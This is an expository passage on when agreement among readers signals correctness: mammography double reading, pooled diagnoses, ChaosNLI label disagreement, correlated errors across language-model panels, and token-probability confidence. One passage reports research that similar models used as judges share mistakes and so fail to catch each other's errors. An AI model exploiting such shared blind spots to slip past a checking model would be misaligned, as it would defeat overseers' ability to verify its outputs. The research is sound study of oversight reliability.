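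The first reader wanted to recall 4.3% of the women without cancer, and the second reader 3.9%. Both readers picked 9,416 of these women. If they had decided independently, they would both have picked about 870, even after we allow for the higher recall rates at a woman's first screening. They also both picked more of the women with cancer than independent readers would have, but the excess was much smaller (3,251 women instead of about 1,890). When both readers voted for recall, the woman had cancer 26% of the time, compared with the 68% we would expect from independent readers of the same accuracy.

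The radiologists read the same image, so a harmless lump that looks suspicious to one will often look suspicious to another. Putting their accuracies into the Bayes formula for independent votes would therefore have given badly overconfident estimates.

The agreement coefficients don't reveal this problem, and kappa can even be misleading. At screenings after the first, the readers agreed on 90% of the women with cancer and 97% of the women without it, but kappa was 0.80 for the women with cancer and 0.51 for the others. As in the invented example with 95% yes items, kappa was lower where nearly all the answers were the same.

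### When neither reader sees anything

Among the 437,096 Norwegian women whom neither radiologist flagged, 735 (0.17%) had an interval cancer, meaning one diagnosed between two screenings. So in the short run, radiologists who agreed that a mammogram was normal were right about 99.8% of the time. But only 0.8% of all the women in the study had a cancer found at the screening or in the two years after it, so someone who called every mammogram normal without looking would have been right 99.2% of the time.

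An interval cancer also doesn't prove that the radiologists missed something, because it may have been invisible at the screening or may not have existed yet. *Survival among women diagnosed with screen-detected or interval breast cancer* (Tsuruda, Hovda and colleagues, 2020) used a Norwegian review in which panels of five radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of women with breast cancer. Of 788 invasive interval cancers, the panels saw no sign of 310 (39%) on the earlier images, minor signs of 254 (32%) and obvious signs of 224 (28%).

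If the same shares hold for the 735 cancers, the radiologists overlooked something obvious in about 210 women, or one in 2,100 of those they both passed. That estimate may be too high, because the panels had the later images and knew where the cancer was, which makes a faint shadow much easier to spot. But it also leaves out missed cancers that didn't cause symptoms within two years. The next screening found 1,650 cancers in women whom neither radiologist had flagged, and the panels judged that 22% of such cancers in their sample had been obvious on the earlier images.

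Among women in England who turned out to have cancer by the end of the next screening, there were 43% whom neither reader had wanted to recall. Many of those cancers must have been invisible or absent at the time. The reference answer is whether a woman has cancer within about three years, and a mammogram contains only part of the information needed to determine that.

### Pooled diagnoses

Most medical questions have more than two possible answers. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, used 1,572 teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where physicians and medical students practise diagnosis. Each user works alone and lists possible diagnoses in order of preference. The reference answer is the diagnosis, or list of diagnoses, the case's author intended.

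The researchers pooled the lists by giving each user's first choice a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. Suppose one doctor lists pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and then pneumonia. A second lists pneumonia, heart failure and then pulmonary embolism, and a third lists heart attack and then pulmonary embolism. Pulmonary embolism gets 1 + 1/3 + 1/2 = 1.83, and pneumonia gets 1/2 + 1 = 1.5. Counting only first choices would give a three-way tie, but the pooled list ranks pulmonary embolism first because all three doctors included it.

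A single user's top three diagnoses included the right one 62.5% of the time. This rose to 75% for groups of two, 80% for groups of five and 85.6% for groups of nine. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* reports the same pattern of shrinking gains for human-only groups on a larger set of cases from the same platform.

When Barnett and colleagues took just one diagnosis from each person and looked only at the group's leading answer, groups of nine still beat individuals by about 20 percentage points. So the groups' advantage didn't come only from their longer lists, which usually had at least three entries while a single user may have listed only one. Groups also did better than specialists. On 166 cases in the specialists' own fields, specialists were right 66% of the time, and pairs of users from other fields were right 78% of the time.

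The leading answer was much less reliable than the list. With the weights above, the top diagnosis of a group of nine was right only 70% of the time. Ignoring the order in which each person listed the diagnoses lowered accuracy to 62%, so a person's ranking contains information that an unweighted count omits.

These were teaching cases, and only a fifth of the users were fully trained physicians, so the percentages may not carry over to a clinic. One of the researchers also had to judge whether each diagnosis matched the reference answer, which isn't always obvious. More importantly here, the results are broken down by group size and not by agreement. They are good evidence for asking nine people instead of one, but we can't learn from them how often a diagnosis is right when seven of the nine name it.

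### Questions without one right answer

A biopsy can settle whether a woman has cancer, but many labelling tasks have no comparable test. In natural language inference, a reader gets a short text and a statement and decides whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. One text describes a person gliding under a huge parachute at sunrise, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. Of 100 people, 50 chose "definitely correct" and 50 chose "neither".

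The example comes from ChaosNLI, a dataset introduced in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020), which collected 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items. About two thirds of the items came from SNLI and MNLI, two standard datasets that already had five labels per item. From these datasets, the researchers chose items on which only three of the five annotators had agreed.

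This lets us check how reliable a three-out-of-five majority is. The majority among the 100 new annotators differed from the original majority on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. One SNLI item describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, with the statement that she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators called the statement definitely correct, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose "neither".

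Small panels often get the majority wrong when opinion is close. If 55% of people would choose one of two labels, a panel of five will have a majority for the other label 41% of the time. Even a panel of 100 will do so about 13% of the time.

Careless annotators could have produced some of the spread, so Nie and colleagues tried to screen them out. They first collected items on which more than 95% of 50 annotators agreed. New annotators had to label five of these without a mistake before they could start, and about 40% of applicants for the SNLI and MNLI items failed. Those who passed did a short training round. After that, about one item in ten was a hidden check, and the researchers blocked anyone whose accuracy on the checks fell below 75% or who got four in a row wrong. The remaining annotators were right on about 92% of the checks.

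The researchers then collected another 100 labels per item from a separate group of annotators for 200 items from each source. The two groups produced very similar spreads. The Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical spreads and 1 for completely different ones, was 0.06 between the groups on the SNLI items and 0.07 on the MNLI items. The study also tested language models from 2018 to 2020, and the best model's distance from the human labels was 0.22 on SNLI and 0.31 on MNLI.

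Yet the majority label was less stable than the spread of labels. The second group's majority matched the first group's on 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MNLI items. When opinion is evenly divided, two large groups can split in nearly the same proportions and still have different majorities. A test that uses the majority label as its reference answer will then mark the same response right or wrong depending on who took part.

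### The case against calibrating to the majority

This creates a problem for calibration tests. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) treats a model as perfectly calibrated if its probabilities exactly match the share of people who chose each answer. It shows that expected calibration error (ECE) gives such a model a poor score.

Suppose people split 70 to 30 on each of 100 items, and the model assigns 0.7 to the more popular label every time. Measured against the majority label, its accuracy is 100% but its confidence is only 0.7, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.30. To reach an ECE of zero, the model would have to assign a probability of 1 to labels that 30% of people reject.

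Baan and colleagues tested this on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI. They compared the exact human shares with the output of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model they had trained for the task, before and after temperature scaling. Besides ECE, they measured how far each set of probabilities was from the human shares, calculated for each item as half the sum of the absolute differences across the labels. If a model assigned 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 to the three labels in the parachute example, where people split 50, 50 and 0, the distance would be (0.40 + 0.42 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.42.

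| Source of the probabilities | ECE | Average distance from human shares |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa after temperature scaling | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Exact human shares | 0.25 | 0 |

The exact human shares have the worst ECE of the three. Temperature scaling removes most of RoBERTa's ECE but barely brings its probabilities closer to the human shares. It lowers the model's confidence on every item, which helps where the model was far too confident but hurts where it was already close to the human shares. The researchers chose the temperature using the test items, so this is about the best the method could have done.

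ECE is a suitable measure if we want to know how likely an answer is to match the majority label. By that standard, the scaled model's confidence is well calibrated and the human shares are underconfident. But the human shares are the right target if we want to predict whether the next person will give the same answer. With the crowd of 1,000 independent readers, a confidence near 1 made more sense than the vote share of 0.70 because the question had a true answer. The parachute question may not have one, in which case the most informative thing a model could report is the share of people who hold each view.

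The alternative needs many labels per item, though. If people are evenly split between two labels and only five of them vote, even a perfect model's probabilities will differ from the observed shares by about 0.19 on average, which is close to RoBERTa's 0.22. With 100 votes, the figure drops to 0.04. Most datasets have only a handful of labels per item, so this comparison can't distinguish a good model from a mediocre one on them.

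### Telling error from difference of opinion

One objection to Baan and colleagues is that some disagreement is just human error, which a model shouldn't learn to reproduce. They accept that separating noise from real disagreement is an important challenge. They also point out that the percentage of people choosing each answer can hide distinct groups. A 50–50 split might mean that everyone finds the item hard, or that two groups understand a word differently and are each quite sure.

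Hidden checks with known answers are good at catching carelessness. ChaosNLI's annotators got about 8% of the checks wrong, and mistakes at that rate would almost never produce 20 wrong labels out of 100, let alone 50. But the checks were deliberately easy, and people may make more mistakes on hard items.

Repeating the survey with new people shows whether the spread of answers is stable, as it was in ChaosNLI. A stable spread rules out chance in who took part, but it doesn't show that every common answer is reasonable. If 30% of people fall for a trick question, about 30% of the next group will too.

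Asking the same person again can also help. *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* uses data from diagnosticians who rated the same mammograms, or the same X-rays of the lower spine, on two occasions. Someone who gives two incompatible diagnoses for the same image must have been wrong at least once. If two readers disagree and each gives the same answer again, their disagreement is more lasting, although one of them may be making the same mistake twice.

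An answer is an error, rather than a different opinion, when there is a reason against it that the person who gave it would have to accept. In the lease example, anyone can count the months and see that 31 March is too early. In breast screening, a biopsy provides such a reason.

Text labels often mix the two. In another ChaosNLI item, an elderly woman is making a design on a loom, and the statement is that she is sewing. The votes were 35 for "definitely correct", 31 for "neither" and 34 for "definitely incorrect". People weave on looms, so many of the 35 probably didn't know what a loom is or didn't think about it. Correcting them would still leave the other 65 divided, because the instructions don't settle whether a woman at a loom might also be doing some sewing. Clearer instructions might bring those annotators to agree, which would show that much of the disagreement was about how to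 interpret the question rather than what the woman was doing.

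## How independent are different models as readers?

In a systematic review, which pools all the studies on a medical question, two people usually extract the data from each paper separately and then compare their results. Jensen, Danielsen and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o extract data from 11 papers on preventing falls. It took 3.5 hours, compared with 25 to 30 hours for the human readers, and 92.4% of its answers were satisfactory. If one model can replace one reader, two different models could replace both. But their agreement would only be good evidence if they didn't make the same mistakes.

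### Two models read the same papers

In one test, researchers gave 17 papers on prostate cancer trials to GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus, both current in April 2024. Each model extracted 23 facts per paper without seeing the other's answers. The answers matched on 87% of the 391 facts, and 94% of the matching answers were right. Where they differed, GPT-4-turbo was right 41% of the time and Claude 50%, so agreement was a useful sign that an answer was right. The researchers then showed each model the other's answers to the 49 disputed questions. The models then agreed on 25 of them, and 76% of those answers were right, compared with 94% for the answers that matched at first. The disputed questions were harder, but the models were also no longer reading independently.

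Seventeen papers are a small sample, and much better models have appeared since. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) tried the same approach on eight papers about repeat knee ligament surgery in children. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were both fully right on 315 of 384 fields and both incorrect on 15. On only 14 fields, one model was fully right and the other incorrect. On the remaining 40, at least one answer was partly right.

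Vivekanantha and colleagues credit the approach's success to the models' complementary strengths and report that at least one model was fully right in 95% of the fields. The counts in their table add up to only 339 of 384 fields, or 88%. The table also shows little sign of complementary strengths. GPT-5.2 was incorrect in 25 fields and Gemini in 21, and both were incorrect in 15. If the models had made their mistakes independently, we would expect both to be incorrect in only one or two fields (25 × 21 / 384 = 1.4). Comparing their answers might still have exposed some of the 15, because two incorrect answers can differ from each other.

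Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*. In February 2026, GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Perplexity's Sonar Pro each extracted 22 facts from 91 papers on AI in brain imaging. The researchers compared the answers with an expert reference, both by exact match and by meaning.

| Models giving the leading answer | Items | Exact match | Same meaning |
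|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 910 | 85.8% | 95.3% |
| Three | 330 | 52.7% | 72.7% |
| Two, with the others split | 321 | 29.6% | 72.0% |

No answer had the most votes in the other 433 items. When answers were judged by meaning, each model alone was right 80% to 83% of the time, so a unanimous answer was clearly more reliable than any one model's. Three votes were hardly better than two, probably because the researchers counted answers with different wording as different answers. Anyone who counts votes on free-text answers should first group those that mean the same thing.

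Unanimous answers were also less accurate on difficult items. Scored by exact match, they were right 96.6% of the time for the simplest facts, 73.2% for the middle group and 38.1% for those that required the most interpretation, although the last figure is based on only 21 items.

Even by the more generous standard, all four models agreed on a wrong answer 43 times. If they had erred independently at their individual rates, all four would have been wrong on only about two of the 1,994 items, and not necessarily with the same answer. Part of the excess arises because some items are harder than others.

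### What shared errors do to agreement

In our earlier example, three readers were each right 80% of the time on questions with four options, and they erred independently. Now suppose that in 30% of cases, all three repeat one reader's answer, perhaps because they all learned it from the same source. This is what we would expect over 1,000 questions:

| Votes | Independent: questions | Probability | With 30% copying: questions | Probability |
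|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 513 | 0.998 | 659 | 0.91 |
| 2–1 | 421 | 0.91 | 295 | 0.91 |
| 1–1–1 | 66 | 0.32 | 46 | 0.32 |

Unanimous answers become more common but less reliable. The old formula predicts about one error in the 659 unanimous answers, but there are 61. A unanimous answer is now no more likely to be right than a two-to-one answer, because a split vote happens only when the readers didn't copy.

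Error correlation measures this kind of dependence. To calculate it for two readers, we mark each of their answers 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and take the ordinary correlation between the two lists. It is 0 if the readers are wrong together only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same questions. The correlation in our example is exactly 0.3.

Together with the error rates, it determines how often both readers are wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula:

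both wrong = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two readers' error rates, and r is the correlation between their errors. If both error rates are 20% and r is 0.3, both readers are wrong on 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.088, or 8.8%, of the questions. That is more than twice the 4% expected if the readers were independent.

### The effective number of readers

A formula from survey sampling, named after the statistician Leslie Kish, converts error correlation into a number of readers:

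n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

k is the number of readers and r is the average error correlation between pairs. The result, the effective number of readers, is how many independent readers would give a vote share that varies as little as this group's does. With a correlation of 0.3, three readers count as 1.9, ten as 2.7 and a hundred as 3.3. However many readers we add, the number never exceeds 1/r, which is 3.33 here.

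This number describes how much the vote share varies and doesn't tell us how likely the majority is to be right. For example, here are two panels with the same error correlation of 0.25 and the same average accuracy of 80%:

- In the copying panel, all readers repeat one reader's answer in a quarter of cases.
- In the other panel, nobody copies. Half the questions are easy and everyone gets them right, while on the other half each reader is right 60% of the time.

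Neither panel can ever count as more than four readers. But with thousands of members, the copying panel is still wrong on 5% of questions, while the other panel's majority is almost never wrong, because 60% is still more than half. More generally, *Odds Law* (2026) states that the majority still approaches the truth as the group grows if the influences that readers share never push their accuracy below one half. On questions where they do, adding readers does not correct the majority's answer.

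Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that the average correlation doesn't determine how often every reader on a panel is wrong, either. Suppose three readers are each wrong half the time, and each pair has an error correlation of zero. If they are fully independent, all three are wrong on one question in eight. But if the number of wrong readers is always odd, all three are wrong on one question in four, and if it is always even, they are never all wrong. We can't distinguish these cases by looking at the readers two at a time.

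Chen also compared 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems. Every model failed on 17 problems (5.2%), about 2.5 times as many as a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. Seventeen is a small number, so this ratio is uncertain (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). On graduate-level science questions without answer options, all the tested models failed together on 12.7% of questions, a higher rate than with options. Options probably hide some shared failures, since at least one model in a large group is likely to guess right.

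### When two models are both wrong

It is more dangerous for two models to choose the same wrong answer than different wrong answers, because disagreement would warn the user. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | If wrong answers were random |
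|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |

The random rate is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while those on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, have four.

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to find which pairs of models share wrong answers most often. Having the same developer raised the rate by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. Having the same base architecture raised it by 7.6 points on Hugging Face. Even after allowing for these factors, the regression predicts a rate 5 points higher on Hugging Face and 13.5 points higher on HELM when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average.

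Models from different developers can be very similar. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A panel that included one of these models would have gained almost nothing by adding the other.

More recent models share wrong answers too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure therefore doesn't support the paper's interpretation that the group collectively knows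 the answer.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They measured similarity with CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), which has the same form as Cohen's kappa: (A − C) / (1 − C). A is the probability that two models give the same answer when each samples from the probabilities it assigns to the options. C is what A would be if the models were independent and each kept its average probability on the right option but spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones.

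For two of our readers, each right 80% of the time on questions with four options, the agreement expected by chance, C, is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 0.653. If one reader copies the other's answer in 30% of cases, their actual agreement, A, rises to 0.757 and CAPA is 0.30. Unlike plain error correlation, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose steadily with accuracy. This worries them because people increasingly use one model to check another, and a checker that makes the same mistakes won't find them. Kim and colleagues found this problem on HELM, where models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, partly by marking a wrong answer as right when the judge had made the same mistake.

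There is a less worrying explanation for at least part of the trend. Suppose all nine readers in a panel are marked wrong on the same 5% of questions, perhaps because the reference answer is wrong or the question misleads everyone. On the rest, each makes independent mistakes. If the independent error rate is 20%, the error correlation is 0.17 and the panel is equivalent to 3.9 independent readers. If that rate drops to 2%, the correlation rises to 0.71 and the panel is equivalent to only 1.3. The correlation rises because the readers make fewer independent mistakes while the shared ones remain, not because they have become more alike in how they read.

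As models improve, a larger share of the panel's remaining errors will be unanimous, unless those "errors" are really mistakes in the reference answers.

### Nine judges and two effective votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the Kish formula to a panel of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models labelled 1,000 items from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI, which has 100 human labels per item, and the majority human label counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent readers. An unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

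All nine models agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them. On the other 681, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Kohli calculates that nine independent models of this accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong, but this panel agreed on the wrong label 29 times. On another 22 items, all nine were wrong but didn't all choose the same label.

Better ways of combining the votes barely helped:

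| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Votes weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted for independent models | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

SNLI and AlphaNLI are the other two parts of ChaosNLI, and in RewardBench the models choose the better of two responses. Dawid-Skene assumes independent errors, so, as expected, it does poorly when the models share many of them. Kohli also tried weights that account for the correlations, which raised accuracy on RewardBench to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI to 86.2%. The last row is a simulation of nine models that keep their individual error patterns but err independently. The best single model has an unfair advantage because Kohli used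 the reference answers to pick it.

### How well does Kohli's conclusion hold up?

The reference answer in ChaosNLI is the label chosen by a majority of people, and that majority is often narrow. When it is, nine models that all choose the runner-up are counted as making nine errors. Of the 51 items on which all nine models were wrong, 36 were among the third of items that people disagreed on most. On average, 35% of people had chosen the label that the models preferred. Some of these shared errors are therefore reasonable minority answers.

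The predicted accuracy of 94% on MNLI is also unrealistic, because the majority labels of two groups of 100 people matched on only 86% of the items. We shouldn't expect a panel of models to match one group of people better than another group does. Measured against 86%, the models fall short by about 14 points instead of 22.

Kohli also looked at clearer items. The panel counted as 2.67 readers on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and as 1.99 on RewardBench, which has fixed reference answers. Ambiguity therefore can't be the whole explanation. But the panel was right on 93% of the RewardBench items, and when errors are this rare, a few wrong reference answers can produce a high correlation, as in our example with the 5% of questions.

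How common that is varies by dataset. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates and audited the answer key. The audit flagged the key's answers to 5.5% of the items as possibly wrong, but removing those items changed the models' average error per item by only about 5%, so most of the shared error came from the models rather than the key.

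Kohli also found that ten human labels per MNLI item, scored against the same reference answers, counted as 5.8 independent readers. This suggests that ambiguity alone doesn't reduce a panel to two. But people also make more careless individual mistakes than models do, which lowers the correlation between their errors without making anyone's vote more useful.

The other objection is that readers who all do well on easy questions and badly on hard ones will have correlated errors even if nothing else connects them. Kohli sorted the items by level of human disagreement and found that difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between predicted and actual accuracy with three levels, and 13.5% with ten. However, a question can be easy for people and hard for models, and human disagreement doesn't measure that kind of difficulty.

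Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, estimated difficulty from the models' own answers instead. They reanalysed data from the two leaderboards, using a method from educational testing that gives each model an ability and each answer option a difficulty. They then checked whether the models still agreed more than these estimates predicted. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some became slightly negative.

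That result may not be good news for model panels, because the measured correlation depends on which models are included. When the same researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, those models seemed to have almost no excess correlation. When they added models from other companies, the correlation among the OpenAI models reappeared. The method attributes a mistake shared by all the models in an analysis to the difficulty of the question, so it finds the least correlation where the models are most alike.

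Suppose every model in a panel answers the lease question with 31 March. We could say that the models share a misunderstanding of notice periods, or that the question is hard for models. Both explanations fit the votes. Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible notion of difficulty can explain any pattern of shared errors, so there is no single correct answer to how much of the correlation comes from difficulty. Goel and colleagues argue that difficulty isn't a significant cause of the trend they found, because similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. But this depends on how they measured difficulty, as does Kohli's figure.

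The cause of shared errors matters less for estimating confidence than for deciding what to do about them. Whatever their cause, shared errors reduce how often unanimous answers are right. If the models share a flaw in their training, a different model might help. Adding another model probably won't help if the question lacks information or its wording is misleading.

So we can't assume that Kohli's 2.2 holds for other tasks, and it probably understates how independent the models are. There is stronger support for the broader conclusion that nine models provide far less evidence than nine independent readers would, since this was true on every task Kohli tried. The accuracies of 90.9% and 63.1% are more useful than the effective number because they directly measure how often answers at each level of agreement matched the reference, but they too would have to be measured again for a new task.

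### Finding shared errors without reference answers

Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to detect shared errors without reference answers, which can be unreliable. They give two models a pair of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72", and ask about each statement separately. If both models accept both statements, both must have accepted the false one.

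Suppose two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The check finds those 6. In the other 4, the models accept the false statement and reject the true one, which looks the same as a correct answer. The check therefore gives a minimum number of shared errors and cannot show that there are none.

The researchers tested the check on open models from five families, after adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes. Across three datasets, 8% to 37% of what two models both accepted was false. Using the check alone, the researchers could prove that at least 2% to 11% was false.

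### Attempts to build more independent panels

Choosing models from different developers reduces the correlation between their errors only slightly. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same developer had an error correlation of about 0.44, and pairs from different developers averaged 0.39. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation (0.60). When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven developers, the panel was equivalent to 1.93 independent readers.

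Gorbett and colleagues found a larger difference in correlation but hardly any benefit. They trained simple classifiers to predict from each model's internal activity whether a claim was true. Pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. By the formula for two readers, about half of the shared errors came from the models' individual error rates, which would produce some overlap even without correlation, so a more independent but less accurate partner can increase shared errors.

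Changing the instructions hasn't worked well either. In *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), giving each attempt at a mathematics problem a different strategy, such as working backwards or trying small cases, didn't improve the results. When Kohli asked the nine judges to reason step by step before answering, their average error correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.46. Using a different type of system also didn't help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised "decision models" for grading text, and the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the decision models.

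Measuring independence and using it to choose or weight the models looks more promising. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a method trained to combine 15 models tended to give more weight to those whose errors differed from the group's (a rank correlation of 0.48). A model's accuracy had almost no effect on its weight. With only 15 models, this pattern could be chance. Chen found that a varied panel beat repeated answers from one model when the individual answers were similar in quality.

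In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) developed a way to choose models without reference answers. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them with a file compressor. If two responses compress much better together than separately, they share a lot of structure. To remove the effects of a response's length and the characters it contains, the researchers shuffled each response and subtracted the value predicted from the shuffled versions.

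On all ten sets of test questions, pairs of models whose responses shared less structure chose the same wrong answer less often, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The relationship was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22. The researchers then used this measure of shared structure to choose panels of five models, and counted an answer only if at least three models gave it. These panels produced about 10% fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones than panels of similarly capable models.

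## How is confidence read from a model's token probabilities, and is it calibrated?

Token probabilities come from a single language model, whereas every estimate so far has needed several readers. Recording the probabilities takes almost no extra work, but you can turn them into a confidence figure in several ways.

### How a model assigns probabilities

A language model uses the text so far to compute a score for each token in its vocabulary. It then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. If only three tokens were possible, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software picks a token using these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next one.

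The probability of a longer piece of text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

The vertical bar means "given", and every factor also depends on the question. In the lease example, the model might assign 0.875 to "30" and 0.96 to "June" given "30". Their product is the 0.84 we used earlier.

### The main readings

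The simplest case is a multiple-choice question whose options have letters, because the whole answer is then a single token. We take the probability of the chosen letter and divide it by the total for all the letters:

confidence = P(B) / (P(A) + P(B) + P(C) + P(D))

The probabilities a model gives to multiple-choice options measure how the options compare with each other. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this method also works when the right answer may be missing, by replacing the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration got much worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

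For an answer in free text, we can use the product over its tokens. Its weakness is that every extra token multiplies the result by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.95, an answer of two tokens scores 0.90 and one of twenty tokens scores 0.36. The length-normalized product corrects for this by taking the nth root, where n is the number of tokens:

confidence = (P(token 1) × … × P(token n))^(1/n)

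Both answers now score 0.95. But length normalization can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose an answer to the lease question has twenty tokens, and the month has a probability of 0.2 while every other token has 0.99. The product is 0.17, but the length-normalized product is 0.91. A plain average is higher still, at 0.95, so it reflects the month's low probability even less.

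P(True) avoids the answer's own tokens. We show the model the question and its proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and compare the probabilities of the two replies:

P(True) = P("True") / (P("True") + P("False"))

If the model assigns 0.72 to "True" and 0.08 to "False", P(True) is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90. Kadavath and colleagues also used a version in which the model replied with the letter of one of two options.

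### One fact in three wordings

A model can assign a high probability to a fact but a low probability to each way of wording it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that can name the capital of France in a word, a phrase or a sentence. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate this example.

| Wording | Tokens | Product | Length-normalized product |
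|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| "It's Paris" | 3 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| "The capital of France is Paris" | 6 | 0.25 | 0.79 |

Together, the three wordings have a probability of 0.97, so the model almost always answers Paris, but no single wording has a probability above 0.40. Length normalization doesn't help, because it gives the same answer three different scores and ranks the longest wording first.

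In the longest wording, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the first token, "The", which has a probability of about 0.26 because the model could have started differently. The next four tokens are practically certain, and "Paris" then gets 0.97. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) makes the more general point that tokens unrelated to the meaning can dominate the score of a free-form answer.

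Several methods get around this. Lettered options leave only one way to write each answer, and P(True) can be high for all three wordings. We could also read only the probability of the token that contains the answer, if we know where it is. Or we could estimate the total probability of all wordings by sampling many answers and grouping those that mean the same.

### Why written reasoning makes an answer look certain

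Most current models write out their reasoning before they answer. That usually makes the answer better, but it makes the answer's token probability less informative, since the probability now depends on the reasoning as well as the question. In the words of probability theory, the chance of an answer is a sum over all the chains of reasoning the model might write:

P(answer) = sum of P(reasoning) × P(answer | reasoning)

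The token probability we can read off after one chain is only the last factor.

Suppose that 70% of the model's attempts at the lease question end with "so the lease ends on 30 June", and the other 30% miscount the months and end with "so the lease ends on 31 March". In both cases, the final answer repeats what the reasoning has already concluded, so its tokens have a probability of about 0.99, which doesn't reflect the model's uncertainty when it counted the months. If many questions are like this one, the answers are right 70% of the time and have a confidence of 0.99, so the ECE is 0.29. The AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers have the same score.

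Kim and Kang found that any change to the text before an answer can change the answer's token probability. Reasoning is an extreme case of this.

### Calibration before and after post-training

In an early study, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested T5, BART and GPT-2 on question answering and concluded that the models' probabilities were not well calibrated.

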